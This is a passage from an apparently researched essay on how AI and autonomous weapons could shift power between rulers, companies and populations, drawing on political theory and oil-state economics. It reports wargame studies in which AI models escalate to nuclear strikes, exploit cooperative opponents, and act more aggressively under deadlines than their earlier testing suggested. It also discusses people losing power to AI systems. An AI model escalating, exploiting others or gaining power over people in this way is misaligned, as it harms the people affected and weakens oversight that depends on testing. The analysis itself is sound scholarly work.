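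The rules strongly influenced these results. Agents could not share the minerals, although in Fearon's theory a split is usually what prevents war. The agent that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and the winner lost no points for the people it killed. Fighting wore down both armies but otherwise did the agents little harm, which in Fearon's theory leaves almost no room for a deal. The games therefore show how these models play when escalation is rewarded and sharing is impossible, but they provide little evidence about whether AI agents would divide a mineral deposit if they could.

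Other studies have found that AI models differ in how they treat rivals. Payne describes an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) of nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this left them worse off. In a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, AI models handling a simulated crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts.

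In the nuclear games, deadlines seemed to affect the agents' behavior most. The table leaves out games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. When there was a deadline, it often attacked near the end, while its opponents were still predicting restraint. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes on the 19th, when Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. This resembles the hidden-information problem Fearon describes, since Gemini underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would go.

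The deadlines came with different stories, such as an expected first strike or a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise comparisons, and the companies have since released much stronger models. But the change in GPT-5.2 matters for anyone testing an AI adviser before use. When it played a copy of itself in a scenario without a deadline, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. A defence ministry that had tested it only in that scenario would have expected it to be cautious in a crisis.

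## What does a ruler still need from the population once machines do the work?

If one owner controlled all the autonomous systems in a country, it would have no armed rival to fight for mines or power stations. Land and electricity would still be scarce, because AI agents can't make more land, and power stations take years to build. The owner and everyone else would instead compete over how to divide these resources and the income from the machines.

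Fearon's reasoning about rival states also applies inside a country. If a population had a 5 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose 10 by revolting, it would do better to accept nothing, because its expected gain from the revolt would be only 5. Anything it received would then depend on the goodwill of the prize's owner, or on what the owner still needed from it.

A population can lose its share of resources even if nobody attacks it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes AI systems outcompeting people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable while the economy grows. Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre earns its owner $2 from each kilowatt-hour of electricity, and a family can pay at most 50 cents. A power company that wants the highest price will supply the data centre first. Families who own land might gain by selling a field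 for a new data centre, but tenants would just pay higher rent.

### Why rulers gave people the vote

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although poorer voters had good reason to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite extended the vote to prevent a revolution. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927.

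The elite could have handed out money instead, but the poor would have expected the payments to stop once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote solved this further commitment problem by letting them keep taxing the rich even when there was no danger.

A simplified version of their model shows why the frequency of the threat matters. Suppose the poor have an income of 1 a year without help and 2 when the rich pay as much as they can. After a revolution the poor would get 1.5, because fighting would destroy part of the country's wealth. The poor value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. The table gives the value of each outcome in a year when the poor could revolt.

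| Outcome | If revolt is possible one year in ten | If revolt is possible six years in ten |
|---|---|---|
| The rich never pay | 10 | 10 |
| The rich pay only in dangerous years | 11.9 | 16.4 |
| Revolution | 15 | 15 |
| The poor get the vote | 20 | 20 |

Payments are enough to prevent a revolution when the poor can revolt often, because they can soon force the rich to pay again. If the poor can rarely revolt, they will prefer revolution to anything less than the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. They posted a correction to their paper in 2018, so its central idea is more reliable than its exact conditions.

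Armed machines would make revolution less attractive. If the value of revolution fell below 10, the poor would not revolt even if the rich never paid, and the rich would have no need to share the vote. The model also assumes that the elite can't take the vote back, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. A ruler with loyal machines might find it much easier to exclude them.

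The argument has some historical support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that after revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands made democratic reforms. But Ingesson and colleagues' findings on conscription suggest that rulers gave people the vote in exchange for military service. Automation would weaken the population under either explanation, because machine soldiers would reduce the need for conscripts and make revolts harder to win.

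### How many supporters a ruler has to reward

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues developed selectorate theory, which explains rulers' behavior by the number of supporters they need. The selectorate is everyone who could help choose the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put the coalition at half the selectorate for a directly elected president. In a British-style parliament it is about a quarter, since the leader needs half the voters in half the districts. The leader of a military junta may need only a few officers.

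A ruler with $1 billion to spend can give 1,000 supporters $1 million each, but 10 million supporters only $100 each. Leaders who depend on many supporters therefore do better to spend the money on things that benefit everyone, such as national defence or a cleaner environment. Supporters in a small group also have more to lose if a new leader replaces them with other people. Autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, according to the Independent Institute's review of *The Logic of Political Survival*, the main book on this theory.

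Leaders also have to worry about revolts by people outside the coalition. Free speech, easy travel and access to information help people work productively, but they help people organise against the government too. Restricting them reduces a leader's revenue if it comes from taxing work, but much less if it comes from oil or foreign aid, which require little work from citizens. In statistical tests, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders with oil or aid income were the best equipped to survive revolutionary threats.

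Income from AI could have the same effect as oil or aid. Unlike oil, AI could also replace some of the officers and officials in the ruler's coalition, whether or not anyone was planning a coup.

### A general strike in two states

Two states each raise 100 a month in taxes and need 60 to pay their soldiers, police and creditors. The first raises 80 from wages and 20 from data centres, while the second raises 20 from wages and 80 from data centres. Then three-quarters of the workers in each state go on strike, and wage tax revenue falls by the same proportion.

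| Monthly revenue | State that taxes wages | State that taxes data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 100 | 100 |
| During the strike, with data centres running normally | 40 | 85 |
| During the strike, with data centres at half their output | 30 | 45 |

The first government can't pay its bills and has to borrow or negotiate. The second still has 25 to spare, so it can wait for the strikers to run out of savings.

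The second government is in trouble only if the people who run the data centres and power stations join the strike. If there were 20,000 of them, the government could offer each one $100,000 to go back to work, for a total of $2 billion. The same sum shared among 20 million strikers would give them only $100 each. The strike might therefore depend on whether a small, well-paid group stayed loyal to everyone else, and automating that group's work would end the government's dependence on them.

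The second government also depends on whoever owns the data centres. If three companies pay most of its taxes, they can threaten to withhold the money or move their business abroad. The government needs its citizens less, but it may have to do what those companies want.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI can do people's work, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people. They compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, whose governments are funded mostly by income from a resource and need productive taxpayers less.

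Suppose a school costs a government $10 million and raises its pupils' lifetime wages by $40 million. With a 30 percent tax on wages, the government gets back $12 million, so the school pays for itself. If machines do most of the work and the school raises wages by only $5 million, the government gets back $1.5 million. Parents may still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine point out that that preference doesn't give a government a financial reason to fund schools.

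Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 percent of its revenue from taxes on companies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If rich countries began to rely on AI companies for revenue the way Saudi Arabia relies on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

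They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, while AI should keep improving. Oil states also still need people to serve as soldiers and officials.

Drago and Laine worry that a state that taxed AI to give its citizens an income might fall behind states that did not. A single owner of the world's autonomous systems would not face this competition and could afford to be generous, but nobody could make it stay generous.

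Some rulers with oil money still look after their people. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and both had been under autocratic rule since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare the two countries, argue that credible threats of revolt pushed Oman's rulers and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

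Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt far less threatening. Their reply is plausible, but much of the argument then depends on force rather than revenue. If Eibl and Hertog are right, a government funded by data centres might still treat people well as long as it has reason to fear them.

### How strong is the evidence from oil?

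*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence that oil wealth makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. It also found a link between oil wealth and the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), however, had found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy. They argued that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, so they followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800.

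*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found both sides partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the rate for the other countries was five times as high.

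One explanation for the change is that governments began to receive more of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and government revenues grew enormously. This explanation fits the timing well, though other things also changed in those decades.

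If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI income will depend on whether companies or governments collect it. So far private companies have owned most of the chips and models, so a large tax on AI, or a state takeover, could have effects like those of the oil nationalisations. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI by the token, the unit of text a model processes, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax could itself make a government less dependent on its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same problem with redistribution, because the state gains power over people who live on its payments.

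Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and its people have benefited greatly. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

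Norway's experience is encouraging for countries that are already democratic. Ross's findings are mostly about dictatorships that stay dictatorships, and offer little evidence that oil money destroys established democracies. But Norway still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it relies on human soldiers and officials. Nobody has seen what happens to a democracy that needs hardly any taxpayers, soldiers or officials.

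### Losing influence without a power grab

*Gradual Disempowerment* goes further than the intelligence curse by describing a process in which nobody has to seek power, and people might lose power to AI systems as well as to a few owners. A company that keeps human managers loses customers to one that automates its decisions. A ministry replaces officials to save money, and an army automates to keep up with its rivals. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but together these decisions remove most of the reasons for the economy and the state to serve people.

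*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how companies could make themselves worse off in this way, even if they all foresaw the result. Suppose there are ten companies, and each can save 20 by replacing its workers. Each company's dismissed workers then spend 50 less, which costs each of the ten companies 5 in sales. A company that automates alone gains 15, but if all ten automate, each saves 20 and loses 50. No company would then benefit from being the only one to rehire its workers, because it would give up savings of 20 to regain sales of 5. In the paper's model, a voluntary agreement between companies would fail, and only a tax on automation fully solves the problem.

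The lost sales would matter less if companies relied less on human customers. Drago and Laine think companies could eventually sell mostly to one another and to governments. Workers would still be harmed, but this would no longer reduce profits, so companies would lose a possible reason to support a tax.

People may not realise how much bargaining power they are about to lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. Governments and workers could therefore be doing well shortly before the collapse.

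Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out conflict and collective action, describing many ways disempowerment could reinforce itself but few ways people could slow it down. People could organise against AI long before it made them powerless, and even the expectation of losing power could cause a political crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance, but argues that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when a strike can still sharply reduce government revenue.

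The labour figures in *The AI Layoff Trap* are consistent with an early stage of automation. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and employers gave AI as a primary reason in more than half the cases, though they may not always give the real reason for layoffs. Even if all these workers were American, they would make up less than a tenth of one percent of the US workforce. The figures show cuts in particular jobs, such as customer support and middle management, but not that governments are about to lose the revenue they get from taxing wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that labour's share of US output stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

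### What people might still hold

Voters could demand a share of the income from AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) describes theories that workers who lose out to technology will want more public spending and support parties that favour redistribution. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. This power would be a great advantage in a country where governments still leave office when they lose elections. But elections can continue after they have stopped deciding much, for example if politicians rely on AI systems to write laws and advise them on which ones to pass.

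Property could protect people better than government payments, which can stop with the next budget. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses universal basic capital, a proposal to give every citizen a stake in productive assets. If citizens owned 30 percent of a country's data centres, they would receive 30 percent of the profits even if none of them had a job. They would still need courts willing to protect their shares from confiscation.

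They would also need to own the right assets. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Land might be a better asset this time if a shortage of it limits how many data centres and power stations companies can build.

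Hume thought that even a tyrant needed guards who were willing to obey. Replacing the guards with machines may remove that need, but legitimacy could still matter if developers trained the machines to obey only a lawful government. A president who cancelled an election might then lose control of the police drones. This safeguard would work only while the president couldn't retrain or replace the drones.

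Finally, people live on land an owner might want, and near the cables, roads and water pipes that data centres use, so they can block a road or cut a power line. Guarding hundreds of kilometres of line is expensive. The rebels in Mali show that even a much weaker side can make a region very hard to govern. But such resistance works best against a ruler who wants to govern the region's people. A ruler who wanted only the land, for solar panels or a mine, could try to drive them out.

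## How has political theory described sovereignty when many actors hold force?

When a ministry, three companies, a dozen militias and a neighbouring state all have armed machines in a country, it is much less obvious who is sovereign there than if one ruler owned them all. Political theorists have argued about such situations for centuries, mostly with swords and muskets in mind. They disagree about whether widely held force eventually settles into a single authority, and much of the disagreement is about conditions that autonomous systems could change.

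### Everyone can kill everyone

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by "secret machination" or by joining others who face the same danger. Nobody is strong enough to feel safe, so even someone who wants only to be left alone has a reason to strike first. Hobbes's solution was for everyone to give up the private use of force to a sovereign powerful enough to punish whoever breaks the agreement. He argued that until such a power exists, there is no law, and so nothing can be unjust.

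Cheap drones bring people closer to the equality Hobbes described, in which even the weakest can kill the strongest, because a killer no longer has to get near the victim. By Hobbes's reasoning, that should make people want a sovereign more. But it also makes the sovereign easier to kill and less able to protect anyone, and Hobbes thought subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

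Hobbes considered the kings of Europe, who pointed guns at one another across their borders, less miserable than individuals at war, because each king protected his own subjects' work. He therefore did not think that everyone with an army needs a ruler above them. The argument for a single sovereign is strongest when individuals or small gangs hold the weapons, and weaker when each armed group can keep a whole population safe.

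In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Other people may own weapons, but they may use them only where the state allows it. The United States has more civilian-owned guns than people, but it still meets the definition because its courts decide which shootings are lawful. A country with far fewer guns may not meet it if a militia runs its own courts in half the provinces. The definition describes the monopoly but doesn't explain how anyone gains it.

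### Bandits who settle down

Hobbes imagined people agreeing to be ruled by a sovereign. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, thought the way European states formed looked more like a protection racket. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people to keep it away. Kings did something similar when they taxed their subjects for defence in wars the kings had helped to start.

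Labaree (2021) emphasises in *The State as Organized Crime* that these rulers were trying to win wars, not build states. War required money, collecting it required officials, and keeping it coming in required getting rid of armed rivals at home. English and French rulers broke up the private armies of great lords and pulled down some of their castles. In earlier work, Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

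Rulers who needed taxes had to bargain with taxpayers, and the bargains limited what rulers could do. Tilly observed that many states founded after 1945 got their weapons from abroad, in return for raw materials or an alliance. Their generals became powerful without such bargains. A government that received a fleet of autonomous drones from a foreign sponsor could be in the same position, able to disarm its rivals without first winning taxpayers' cooperation.

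The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why a bandit might give up wandering and start to govern. A roving bandit takes everything, because anything left behind will go to the next bandit. A bandit who controls a territory does better by taking a regular share, keeping other bandits out and leaving people a reason to work.

Suppose a village has a harvest of 100. A roving bandit takes all of it, and the villagers then plant so little that each later raid brings in only 10. A bandit who settles there and takes 40 percent of each harvest leaves the villagers enough reason to grow 80, so the bandit collects 32 a year.

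| Years | Total taken by raiding | Total taken by settling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 32 |
| 3 | 120 | 96 |
| 5 | 140 | 160 |

A bandit gains from settling in a village only if he expects to hold it for at least about five years. If drones made territory easy to raid and hard to hold, armed groups would have less reason to govern it.

The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested Olson's idea in eastern Congo in *On the Origins of the State* (2020). When the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the output and protected the sites. When the price of gold rose, they instead set up administrations in the villages where miners spent their earnings, because gold was easy to hide at the mines.

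In this respect a data centre resembles a coltan mine, because nobody can hide its heat output or power lines. A copied AI model is more like gold, which is easy to hide. An armed group might find it worthwhile to govern the district around a data centre, but it would struggle to tax everyone who had downloaded a model.

### Nozick's dominant agency

In Tilly's and Olson's accounts, rulers gained power by force. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether something like a state could arise even among people who mostly respected one another's rights and had no wish to create one.

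The argument begins with people who have no government and must defend themselves. Neighbours form associations whose members all come to the aid of anyone in the group who calls. This is inconvenient because everyone is always on call, even to a quarrelsome or paranoid member. Two members may also call for help against each other. If an association stayed out of such quarrels, it might split into warring factions, so it adopts a procedure for finding out who is right. Then it hires people to provide protection full time, and businesses begin to sell protection to anyone who will pay.

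Several agencies now operate in the same area. Sooner or later one of them tries to punish a client whom another believes to be innocent. Nozick thought only three outcomes were worth considering:

1. One agency keeps winning the battles, and the loser's clients move to the winner.
2. Each agency wins close to its own headquarters, so people either move house or change agency, and a border forms between the two.
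3. The agencies are evenly matched, get tired of fighting and agree to obey a common court.

In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes. Unlike most goods, such as cars, protection is worth less when other people have bought better protection. A family with the second-best protector is at a disadvantage whenever it quarrels with a client of the best one. Customers therefore leave the weaker agencies, which become weaker still.

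The dominant agency then forbids outsiders from using methods it considers unreliable to punish its clients. Nozick called an agency with this monopoly an ultraminimal state, because it still protects only those who pay. But the outsiders have lost their usual means of defending themselves, so the agency owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to provide it is to protect them too. The result is a minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) identifies the last two steps, to the ultraminimal state and then to the minimal state, as the difficult ones, since an anarchist can object both to the ban and to making some people pay for the protection of others.

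In Nozick's third outcome, two agencies share a court, which he says makes them parts of "one unified federal judicial system". An anarchist could accept the same facts but deny that the result is a state, because there are still two agencies and clients can still switch between them. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* describes such a reply by the philosopher Aeon Skoble, who thinks Nozick's own reasons support a polycentric order, in which several legal systems operate side by side. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a state and partly about whether the agencies would stay separate.

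### Friedman's market for protection

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973, the economist David Friedman defended anarcho-capitalism, a system in which people buy policing and law from private firms. He argued that these firms could coexist peacefully because one that fought its rivals would fail even if it won every time. Fighting is expensive, clients don't want it near their homes, and a firm without clients can't pay its troops.

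Friedman argued that governments can fight wars because it is so hard for people to leave them. He imagined a world where everyone lives in a mobile home and speaks the same language. When the president of France announces conscription and new military taxes, almost everyone drives out of the country by the next morning.

In *Anarchy and Efficient Law*, Friedman (1996) argued that any two agencies that expected regular disputes would avoid fighting by agreeing in advance on a private court and the rules it would apply. He compared them to insurance companies, which settle most claims between their customers without a trial because they know they will deal with each other again. In one study he cited, fewer than 10 percent of medical malpractice claims went to trial.

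The comparison with insurers is weaker than it looks, because insurers negotiate knowing that a public court can settle their dispute and that the state will enforce its decision. Protection agencies that can't agree have only force to fall back on. Friedman accepted this. He thought the original terms between agencies would reflect what each could threaten, and would change little afterwards, much as national borders don't move every time one country gets slightly richer. If such a system had somehow begun in the American South in the 1840s, he wrote, enslaved people might have bargained their way to freedom, but on very bad terms.

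### Scale and the cost of fighting

Both stories are consistent, so the choice between them depends on their assumptions, most importantly about how large an agency has to be. Friedman accepted that two or three agencies covering the whole United States might conspire to become a government, but he guessed there would be closer to 10,000. Given the population at the time, each would have had about 20,000 customers.

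The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in December 2005, said a student had asked him why states have lasted for thousands of years if small protection agencies are so efficient. Caplan answered that early communities were too small to support more than one protector, which became a government and has kept competitors out ever since. A reader objected that this accident would have had to happen almost everywhere. Friedman added in the comments that the efficient size is probably larger for fighting than for enforcing rights. Twenty officers may be enough to catch burglars in a town but useless against an army. Whether small agencies are efficient therefore depends largely on how much they fight one another.

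The cost of fighting also matters. Suppose two agencies disagree about a client, and whichever backs down loses $1,000 in future business. If both stand firm, they fight, and each has an even chance of losing that business. The table shows what an agency gains on average by fighting a rival that won't back down, compared with giving in.

| Cost of the fight to each agency | Average gain from fighting rather than backing down |
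|---|---|
| $20,000, for a gun battle between employees | −$19,500 |
| $300, for a drone raid | $200 |

When fighting is expensive, a protection agency would rather give in than fight a stubborn rival, so both have good reason to accept a court. If fighting is cheap, though, each agency does better by standing firm, whatever its rival does. The two would still be better off tossing a coin and saving the $300 cost of fighting, but each would be tempted to ignore the result. *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (Cowen and Sutter, 2005) similarly notes that anarcho-capitalism would probably be quite violent if conflict were always cheap.

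Cowen and Sutter's main objection is that peace between agencies could be dangerous too. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, had argued that arbitration enforces itself because every agency saves money by avoiding a fight, while a cartel has to stop its members from cheating. Cowen and Sutter accept that a cartel needs more cooperation, but argue that a network of agencies that arbitrates needs rules about who belongs, who judges disputes and how to expel members that ignore a ruling. The network can use the same rules against a newcomer by refusing to arbitrate with it. The newcomer then has to fight or give in over every dispute, and it loses its customers either way.

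An organization formed to reduce violence can later use its power for other ends. Colleges founded the NCAA, which runs American college sport, in the early 1900s to agree on rules that would make football less violent. It later used its power over the rules to limit what colleges could give their athletes. *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (Hanson, 2000) suggests a compromise in which private law is subject to antitrust regulation. But enforcing the regulations against a group of armed companies would take an organization with powers much like a state's.

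| Condition | Favours one dominant agency | Favours many agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient size | Large, especially for fighting | Small |
| Cost of a fight compared with what it can win | Low | High |
| Customers | Tied to a place | Able to switch quickly |
| Agency's income | Mines, data centres or a foreign sponsor | Customers' fees |
| Newcomers | The existing network can shut them out | Other agencies will arbitrate with them |

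Autonomous forces would probably weaken Friedman's case. They make raids cheaper, and they make an agency's forces less dependent on its customers, a dependence his argument relies on. An agency whose guards must be paid regularly is in trouble soon after its customers leave. An agency with a stockpile of drones could go on fighting for months, or use the drones to stop customers from leaving. Small agencies would have a better chance if the same drones made it very expensive to conquer a neighbourhood. This is the low decisiveness that Hirshleifer thought anarchy needed to last.

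Friedman also studied medieval Iceland, which had courts and laws but no king or police. A victim's family enforced the judgment itself or sold its claim to someone stronger. People could choose which chieftain to follow, and chieftains could buy and sell their positions. The system lasted for more than three centuries. In the thirteenth century, however, a few families acquired most of the chieftaincies and fought one another for control. Between 1262 and 1264, the Icelanders accepted the rule of the king of Norway. The case offers some evidence for Friedman's view because the system lasted so long, but also for Nozick's because of how it ended.

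The agencies would also have foreign neighbours, as the example of the Norwegian king shows. Friedman called defence against other states a hard problem, because everyone in an area benefits from it whether they pay or not. If no voluntary solution worked, he would have kept a government for defence alone, because Washington's taxes were lower than Moscow's.

### Several authorities in one place

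Force may also stay divided without becoming a market. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the political scientist Hedley Bull considered whether the world could return to something like medieval Europe, where a knight might owe obedience to a local lord, a king, the emperor and the pope, none of whom was supreme. In a modern version, which Bull called "new medievalism", people in Glasgow, for example, might be so unsure whether to obey Edinburgh, London, Brussels or New York that the British government could no longer assume its authority came first.

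Bull saw signs of this in European integration, separatist movements, multinational companies and violence by private groups. He concluded that they had not yet replaced the system of states. He did not look forward to that change, because medieval Europe had been more continuously violent than the state system that followed.

Studies of rebel-held territory show how overlapping authority works in practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross estimates that around 200 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest. In *Rebel Rulers* (2011), the political scientist Zachariah Mampilly described how the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, ran their own police and courts while the government they were fighting kept paying for teachers and doctors in the same towns. Both sides wanted the residents' loyalty and did not want to be held responsible for closing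 the hospitals.

*Rebelocracy* (2016), by the political scientist Ana Arjona, compares communities under armed groups during Colombia's civil war. Groups that expected to stay usually created some kind of order, while those that were fighting a rival for the area or had little discipline often did not. This fits Olson's theory, but Arjona found that residents also affected how armed groups ruled. Where a community already had effective and respected courts or councils, an armed group tended to leave most affairs to them, because taking over would have provoked resistance.

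Rebels need local cooperation partly because they need information, food and recruits. Autonomous drones could provide some of the information and replace some of the recruits, which might make it easier for rebels to ignore a respected village council. Drones wouldn't help much to settle a dispute over a well or an inheritance, but an AI agent might, and a group that supplied one could offer residents a working court with hardly any trained staff. The residents might then come to depend on whoever had set up the agent.

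In northern Mali, neither the army nor the rebels have managed to provide much protection. Overlapping authority there has mostly meant that several armed groups make demands on people without protecting them.

### Republics that divide force on purpose

Hobbes feared anarchy most, but people also have reason to fear the sovereign. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney traced a tradition of republican thought that sees in both anarchy and despotism the danger that someone can use violence without restraint. Its answer is to arrange institutions so that the holders of force restrain one another. Deudney called such an order "negarchy", to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy.

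His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on one another or conduct their own foreign policy, but kept militias. The federal government had a small army, and Congress controlled its funding. In *The Federalist* in 1788, James Madison estimated that the country could support a standing army of at most 30,000, and that a president who used it against the states would face nearly half a million armed citizens under the command of their state governments.

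The arrangement lasted about seventy years and ended in a civil war, in which militias meant to restrain a tyrant in Washington helped eleven states fight to preserve slavery. The federal government came out of the war much stronger. Deudney's theory does not require such a balance to last forever, but the case shows how much the balance depends on the parties agreeing about what they are defending.

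Madison argued in Federalist No. 46 that state militias could resist a federal army because they would far outnumber it. Autonomous systems would weaken that argument in two ways. A president with a million drones would not need a soldier for each one, so the size of the population would no longer limit the size of the army. The number of drones the militias had would also be a poor measure of their independence. If fifty state governors each owned 10,000 drones that ran on one company's software, the company might be able to ground them all. A republic that wanted its states to restrain its president would have to divide control of the software as carefully as control of the weapons.

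### Forecasts of leaving the state behind

Some writers expect technology to free people from states without fighting. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the investor James Dale Davidson and the journalist William Rees-Mogg argued that computers were reducing what anyone could gain from large-scale violence. They predicted that encryption would let people keep their wealth in digital money that no government could reach. The rich would move wherever taxes were lowest, governments would have to treat citizens as customers, and the large welfare states would run out of money.

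The book correctly predicted digital money before Bitcoin appeared in 2009. It also correctly predicted that many people would be able to work from anywhere, and dozens of countries now offer visas to attract them. But the tax base has not collapsed. Taxes in the average OECD country came to about 33 percent of national output in 2000 and about 34 percent in 2023.

Governments learned to cooperate, and more than a hundred jurisdictions now share information about foreigners' bank accounts, which ended much of the secrecy that tax havens used to sell. Digital money was also easier for governments to reach than the book predicted, because its owners live in some state's territory and mostly trade through companies with physical offices. In 2022 the US government seized bitcoin worth about $3.6 billion that hackers had stolen from an exchange in 2016. Investigators traced the transactions and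 found the keys in a suspect's online storage account.

In *The Network State* (2022), the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposed building new states out of online communities. A community would learn to act together, buy pieces of land around the world and eventually win diplomatic recognition from existing states. Several groups have tried the early steps, for example by setting up temporary towns and a school on an artificial island in Malaysia, but no government appears to have recognised any of them as a state.

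Próspera, a private city in Honduras, went further than most projects of this sort. A 2013 Honduran law allowed it to have its own regulations and a low-tax regime. The country's congress repealed the law in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's developer turned to legal action rather than force, claiming almost $11 billion from Honduras at an international tribunal. Although the city was designed to escape government, it needed a tribunal created by a treaty between governments to defend its right to do so.

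Both books underestimate how much economic activity is tied to one place. Farms, ports and gigawatt data centres cannot move abroad the way a programmer with a laptop can. If more of the world's income came from data centres, governments could find the richest taxpayers more easily than they could in 1997.

### Companies and machines as political actors

Governments might have to share authority with the companies that own data centres. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), an essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the largest technology companies already exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, because they write and enforce the rules there. Among his examples, Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, while he was still president, although no law or court required them to.

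Some decisions by companies have also affected wars. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships with naval drones. Ukraine owned the drones and chose the target, but it could not carry out the attack as planned without SpaceX's cooperation.

A company that can refuse to provide a service is not necessarily sovereign in the sense of having final authority. When X, Elon Musk's social network, defied a Brazilian judge in August 2024, Brazil blocked it nationwide. X then obeyed the judge's orders, paid its fines and was back online in October. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government can punish a company without getting it to accept the government's terms. These companies have bargaining power, but they depend on states for property rights,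 electricity and permission to operate.

The East India Company came much closer to sovereignty than today's technology companies, which have markets but no armies. In the early nineteenth century it had more than 200,000 soldiers, collected taxes and ruled much of India. But final authority stayed with the British state. Parliament had supervised the Company's rule in India since the 1770s, and in 1858, after a huge rebellion, it transferred the Company's territories to the Crown. Autonomous weapons could make it easier for a company to acquire an army again, since it would no longer have to recruit 200,000 people in public.

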